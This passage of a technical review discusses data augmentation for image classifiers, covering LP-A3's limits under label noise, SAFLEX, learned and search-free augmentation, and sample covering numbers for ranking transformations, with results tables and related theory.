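The experiments also spread the wrong labels evenly over the classes, which makes them easier to handle. Even with 90% of CIFAR-100's labels wrong, about 10% of the images in a class carry the right label and under 1% carry any particular wrong one. Real mistakes tend to cluster on classes that look alike. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, discuss earlier experiments in which augmentation helped substantially with evenly spread errors, even at an 80% error rate, but helped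 little and sometimes did harm when the errors depended on the content of the images. LP-A3's gains may not carry over to such errors.

Training on hard images too early can also reduce accuracy. *When to Learn What* (2023), by Hou, Zhang and LP-A3 co-author Zhou, found that standard augmentation lowered test accuracy for roughly the first 70 epochs on a reduced version of CIFAR-10. LP-A3's results are mixed. It helped most early in training on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10, adding it to Mixup, which blends pairs of images, left accuracy 0.6 points lower after 50 epochs.

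The LP-A3 paper reports clean accuracy but not robust accuracy, and the first doesn't measure the second. Its search tries to avoid images that lower the network's confidence, which are the images adversarial training looks for. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2024) addresses robustness directly by learning an augmentation policy to use with adversarial training, which tends to overfit.

### Later work on learned augmentation

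Huang's group returned to the problem of damaged labels in *SAFLEX* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024), writing that LP-A3 "risks introducing false positives", meaning altered images that no longer match their label. SAFLEX takes altered images from any other method rather than generating its own. It uses a validation set, a separate group of labelled images, to decide which altered images to keep and how to label them.

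At each training step, SAFLEX computes the weight update that would most reduce the loss on a batch of validation images. It then estimates how well training on each altered image with each possible label would match this update. SAFLEX gives the image the label that matches best, with a little randomness, and drops the image if training on even that label would move the weights against the update.

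Ding and colleagues tested SAFLEX on the same eight medical datasets and copied LP-A3's results from the original paper. These are the average accuracies for a ResNet-18:

| Augmentation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.23% |
| RandAugment | 83.29% |
| RandAugment with SAFLEX | 85.37% |
| Mixup | 84.36% |
| Mixup with SAFLEX | 85.71% |
| LP-A3 | 85.74% |

SAFLEX recovered most of the accuracy lost with the other methods but didn't beat LP-A3 on average. Each version of SAFLEX was ahead of LP-A3 on four datasets and behind on four. On tissue images, RandAugment with SAFLEX reached 64.32%, four points lower than with no augmentation. SAFLEX is more convenient because it works with any source of altered images and added about 42% to the time per epoch in this test. Ding and colleagues say LP-A3 takes significantly longer and needs careful tuning, but they give no timings for it.

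The validation set makes SAFLEX less dependent on the network's own confidence, but it has to be large and accurate enough to be a good guide, which is hard to achieve when only 400 labels exist. Hou and colleagues also use validation images, to train a small network that chooses operations for each image. Christensen and colleagues use them to adjust the strength of each operation during training.

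Other results cast doubt on whether generating harder images requires such an elaborate search. Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, found that random augmentation was still competitive with adversarial augmentation. Xiao, Yu and Yu (2025), in *Sample-aware RandAugment*, kept RandAugment's list of transformations and used the network's confidence only to set their strength, changing easy images strongly and hard images mildly. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 78.31% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.24 points above the previous best search-free method.

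Language models can now write augmentation code. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) compared the best of ten such programs with the best of 6,000 random combinations of standard operations. After 20 epochs on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 58.25% with the program and 50.27% with the combination. These short runs don't show whether the lead would last through full training.

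## Choosing which image changes a classifier should ignore

LP-A3 searches for a new version of each image during training. Most training instead uses a few standard changes that someone has to choose, such as flips, crops and rotations. Training a classifier with each candidate change and comparing the results takes a lot of computation. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, Zhu, An and Huang (2021) proposed a number for ranking the candidates before any training.

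A classifier is invariant to a change if it gives the same output for an image and its changed version. Invariance often narrows the generalization gap, which is the difference between accuracy on training images and on new images. Zhu and colleagues reason that invariance to a change should help more if the change turns more training images into near-copies of each other, because the classifier then has fewer separate images to memorise.

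### Orbits and sample covers

The orbit of an image is the set of all versions that the chosen transformations can produce from it. A horizontal flip gives an orbit of two images, and rotation gives a continuous range. A sample cover is a subset of the training images from which the transformations can produce all the others, either exactly or to within a distance r. The sample covering number, N, is the size of the smallest such subset.

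Suppose a dataset has six images: three rotated copies of a picture of a mug, two of a picture of a chair, and one picture of a lamp. If the transformations include every rotation, then one picture of each object is enough to recover all six images, so N = 3.

Zhu and colleagues measure how closely one image recovers another by the distance between them, defined as the length of the shortest path from one to the other. Movement within any orbit counts as zero, and all other movement counts at its Euclidean length. The path may pass through the orbits of other training images.

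### What the theory guarantees

The first result bounds the Rademacher complexity of a class of models. This measures how closely the best model in the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training images. Models that match random signs well can memorise, so their generalization gap may be large. For invariant models with outputs between −B and B, and a cover that recovers all n training images exactly,

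$$\text{complexity} \;\leq\; 24B\sqrt{\frac{N}{n}}$$

The complexity cannot exceed B, because no output exceeds B. The bound is therefore informative only if N/n is below 1/576. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the cover must contain fewer than about 87 images. Under rotation, the cover contains all 50,000, because no image in the dataset is an exact rotated copy of another.

The factor of 24 comes from a general-purpose proof and isn't necessary. An invariant model must give all three mug images the same output, so random signs on them partly cancel. Applying this to every group of recovered images gives a bound of B√(N/n), which is 0.71B in the six-image example, compared with 17B from the original formula. But even the sharper bound rises to B when N = n.

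A second theorem drops the need for exact recovery. It assumes that a model's output changes by at most κ per unit of distance in the input. If an image lies within r of its stand-in in the cover, the two outputs then differ by at most κr. A larger r allows a smaller cover, but it adds an error to the complexity bound of

$$4\kappa r\sqrt{1 - \frac{N}{n}}$$

In one of the CIFAR-100 experiments below, r is 9.4 and the cover for cropping has 863 of 1,000 images, which makes this error 13.9κ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the bound improves on the trivial one only when κ is below about 0.07. Ordinary networks seem to be much more sensitive than that, since changes with a length of only 0.14 made Fazlyab and colleagues' ordinarily trained network misclassify most CIFAR-10 images. The covering number can therefore be used to rank transformations, but not to predict the size of the gap.

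The effect of invariance is easiest to see in linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values. Invariance to mirroring forces mirrored pixels to have equal weights, which halves the number of free weights. Invariance to every circular shift along a row of d pixels makes all the weights equal, and on random data this lowers the complexity bound by a factor of √d. The paper states that the bound for shifts also shrinks faster as the dataset size n grows, at a rate of 1/n rather than 1/√n, but its formula for linear models gives 1/√n.

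### Estimating the covering number

1. Pick about 1,000 training images at random.
2. Generate versions of each one. Zhu and colleagues used every whole degree from −30 to 30 for rotation and 50 random crops for cropping.
3. For every pair of images, find the smallest Euclidean distance between any version of one and any version of the other. With 50 crops per image, this takes about 1.2 billion comparisons.
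4. Find the cheapest route between each pair, allowing stops at other images. If A is 4 from B and B is 3 from C, then A is at most 7 from C, even if the direct distance is 10.
5. Choose r and cluster the images around central images. Count the centres, plus every image further than r from its centre.
6. Repeat step 5 for every possible number of clusters and keep the lowest count.

The count can be higher than the true covering number of those images but never lower, because an incomplete search can only miss a smaller cover. The procedure also differs from the paper's formal definition, which measures continuous paths. A flip jumps between two separate points, so under that definition it would bring no images closer together. The procedure counts the jump as zero distance, which fits the purpose better.

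### How well the ranking worked

Zhu and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 with each transformation as data augmentation. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100, with covering numbers for 1,000 images at r = 9.4.

| Transformation | Covering number | Clean accuracy | Generalization gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 60.06% | 39.91 |
| Flip | 945 | 66.49% | 33.48 |
| Rotation | 921 | 67.79% | 32.17 |
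| Crop | 863 | 72.44% | 27.53 |

The order is right, but the sizes of the differences don't match. Flipping lowers the covering number by only 5 and the gap by 6.4 points, while cropping lowers the covering number by 87 and the gap by 12.4 points.

On CIFAR-10, cropping again had the smallest covering number, and it cut the gap from 14.57 to 7.48 points. The order was also the same on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with eight broad classes. This agreement is limited evidence because a random ranking of three transformations is right one time in six, and the three datasets aren't independent tests, since they all consist of similar photographs.

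The fourth dataset, ShapeNet, contains 3D models of objects, so Zhu and colleagues could test changes of viewpoint. These had by far the smallest covering number, and augmenting the training data with them cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 8.18 to 3.09 points. About half of that reduction came from lower training accuracy and half from a rise in test accuracy from 91.81% to 94.38%. With only 100 training images per class, test accuracy rose from 67.75% to 78.13%. However, each object came with 24 ready-made views, so this augmentation showed the network sides of the object that flipping or cropping a single image could not.

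All these accuracies are probably a little too high, because Zhu and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on the test images.

### More invariance doesn't always mean higher accuracy

In another ShapeNet experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained on the original images and penalized any difference between the outputs for an image and for another view of the same object. They measured worst-case consistency, the share of test images whose predicted class stayed the same across all 24 views.

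Without the penalty, consistency was 62.0% and test accuracy was 91.81%. With a penalty weight of 1, consistency rose to 86.9% and test accuracy peaked at 94.68%. A weight of 100 raised consistency to 89.8% and gave the smallest gap, 1.03 points, but test accuracy fell back to 91.85% because the network no longer fitted its training images as well.

The covering number doesn't measure this drawback because it doesn't account for training error. The paper's last appendix gives a clearer example, using a plain network with two hidden layers on ShapeNet. Cropping cut that network's gap from 12.23 to 1.58 points but lowered test accuracy from 86.67% to 83.55%. Viewpoint changes left a slightly larger gap of 2.00 points but raised accuracy to 88.28%. The covering number also wrongly predicted which of the two would give the smaller gap.

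### Where the ranking fails

On CIFAR-10, the appendix adds colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, and cutout, which covers part of the image with a rectangle. Here r is 7.6.

| Transformation | Covering number | Normalized | Generalization gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 954 | 954 | 14.57 |
| Colour jitter | 372 | 963 | 14.18 |
| Cutout | 902 | 963 | 12.75 |
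| Flip | 946 | 964 | 10.33 |
| Rotation | 909 | 939 | 10.05 |
| Crop | 863 | 909 | 7.48 |

Colour jitter has by far the smallest covering number but hardly narrows the gap. It can darken images and reduce their contrast, which brings all images closer together, even those of different classes. A classifier then has to be more sensitive to tell the classes apart, and the covering number doesn't account for that. Cutout also has a smaller covering number than rotation and flipping, although it helps less than either. Across the five transformations, the rank correlation between covering number and gap is −0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

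Zhu and colleagues correct for this by also measuring how much each transformation shrinks the smallest distance between images of different classes. Cropping and rotation correctly rank first on the normalized measure. But the other three transformations score almost the same as each other and worse than no transformation, even though each one narrowed the gap.

The results on ShapeNet did not depend much on how many images were used for the estimate, so a small sample seems to be enough. The choice of candidate image changes matters more. The raw ranking worked for flips, rotations, crops and viewpoint changes, which mostly move the contents of an image around, but failed for the two changes that alter pixel values directly. It seems reasonable to use the ranking to compare geometric changes, then do a short training run to check that accuracy on held-out images improves.

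### Later work on invariance and generalization

Later studies support a link between invariance and accuracy, though not always the explanation that Zhu and colleagues gave. In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) compared 150 ImageNet models. They scored each model's invariance to rotation by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. An image scores zero if rotating it changes the predicted class. Otherwise, it scores the geometric mean of the model's confidence before and after rotation. The invariance scores had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, including on test sets of sketches and artworks.

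This doesn't show that invariance caused the higher accuracy. Accurate models also tend to be confident, and confidence is part of the score. Models trained on much larger datasets did well on both measures, so the extra data may explain both. In a small comparison of ResNet-50 networks, Deng and colleagues found that extra training data seemed to help more than heavier augmentation.

*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) tested whether invariance explains the benefit of augmentation. It compared ordinary networks trained with random flips against networks designed to be exactly invariant to flips. The ordinary networks did better on small and medium datasets, although the invariant ones should have done at least as well if invariance were the whole explanation. The invariant networks caught up only as the amount of data grew.

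Geiping and colleagues also built a dataset from rotated copies of ten images, where the task was to recognise which image had been rotated. Flips and crops improved accuracy even though rotation alone can't produce a flipped or cropped image. The researchers attribute part of the benefit, which a covering number can't measure, to the randomness that augmentation adds to training, because it leads to weights that can change more without raising the loss much.

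The best choice also depends on the size of the dataset. Geiping and colleagues calculated how many extra real images would raise accuracy as much as a given augmentation. With 50,000 images, a varied mix of transformations raised accuracy as much as about 100,000 more images would. This benefit shrank quickly with larger datasets, but their fitted curves suggest that simple flips would still help at up to 350,000 images.

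Evidence on building invariance into the network is mixed. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier texture experiments with little training data, in which a rotation-invariant design beat ordinary networks trained on rotated images. It also cites a 2025 finding that networks without the symmetry built in generalise worse when they observe only part of an orbit, the set of an image's transformed versions.

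Theory can give an exact figure for the benefit in simpler settings. In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) studied a method that fits smooth functions to data. They proved that invariance to a finite group of transformations helps as much as multiplying the number of training examples by the size of the group. For example, invariance to the four quarter-turns of an image would make each example count as four. The result requires that the right answer stay exactly the same after every transformation and that the transformations be reversible. Cropping is not reversible, but Zhu and colleagues' covers also work for irreversible changes.

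*The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) examines how transformations that are too strong can hurt generalization. Its bound on the generalization gap has three parts: how far augmentation shifts the training images away from real ones, how much the model depends on individual training images, and how much it depends on the particular transformations sampled. Stronger transformations should reduce the second part but increase the first. For instance, a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

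In Bouyahia and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the bound followed the measured gap as rotations and shifts became stronger. The first part of the bound dominated and the other two stayed fairly stable, so the tests show the harm of strong augmentation more clearly than its benefit.

Training doesn't need to use every transformation in the chosen group. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) proved in *Data Augmentation* that, for a broad class of classical learning problems, a random subset gives the same learning rates as the full group, apart from an error that vanishes as the subset grows. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) showed in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* that, under certain smoothness conditions, training can reuse one fixed random sample throughout. The sample only has to grow with the logarithm of the group's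 size. Making the tolerance ten times stricter requires 100 times as many transformations, compared with 10,000 times as many under the standard guarantee for drawing new ones at every step. Reusing the sample reduces the number of valid transformations that must be found, but not the computation, because every training step still has to process the whole sample.
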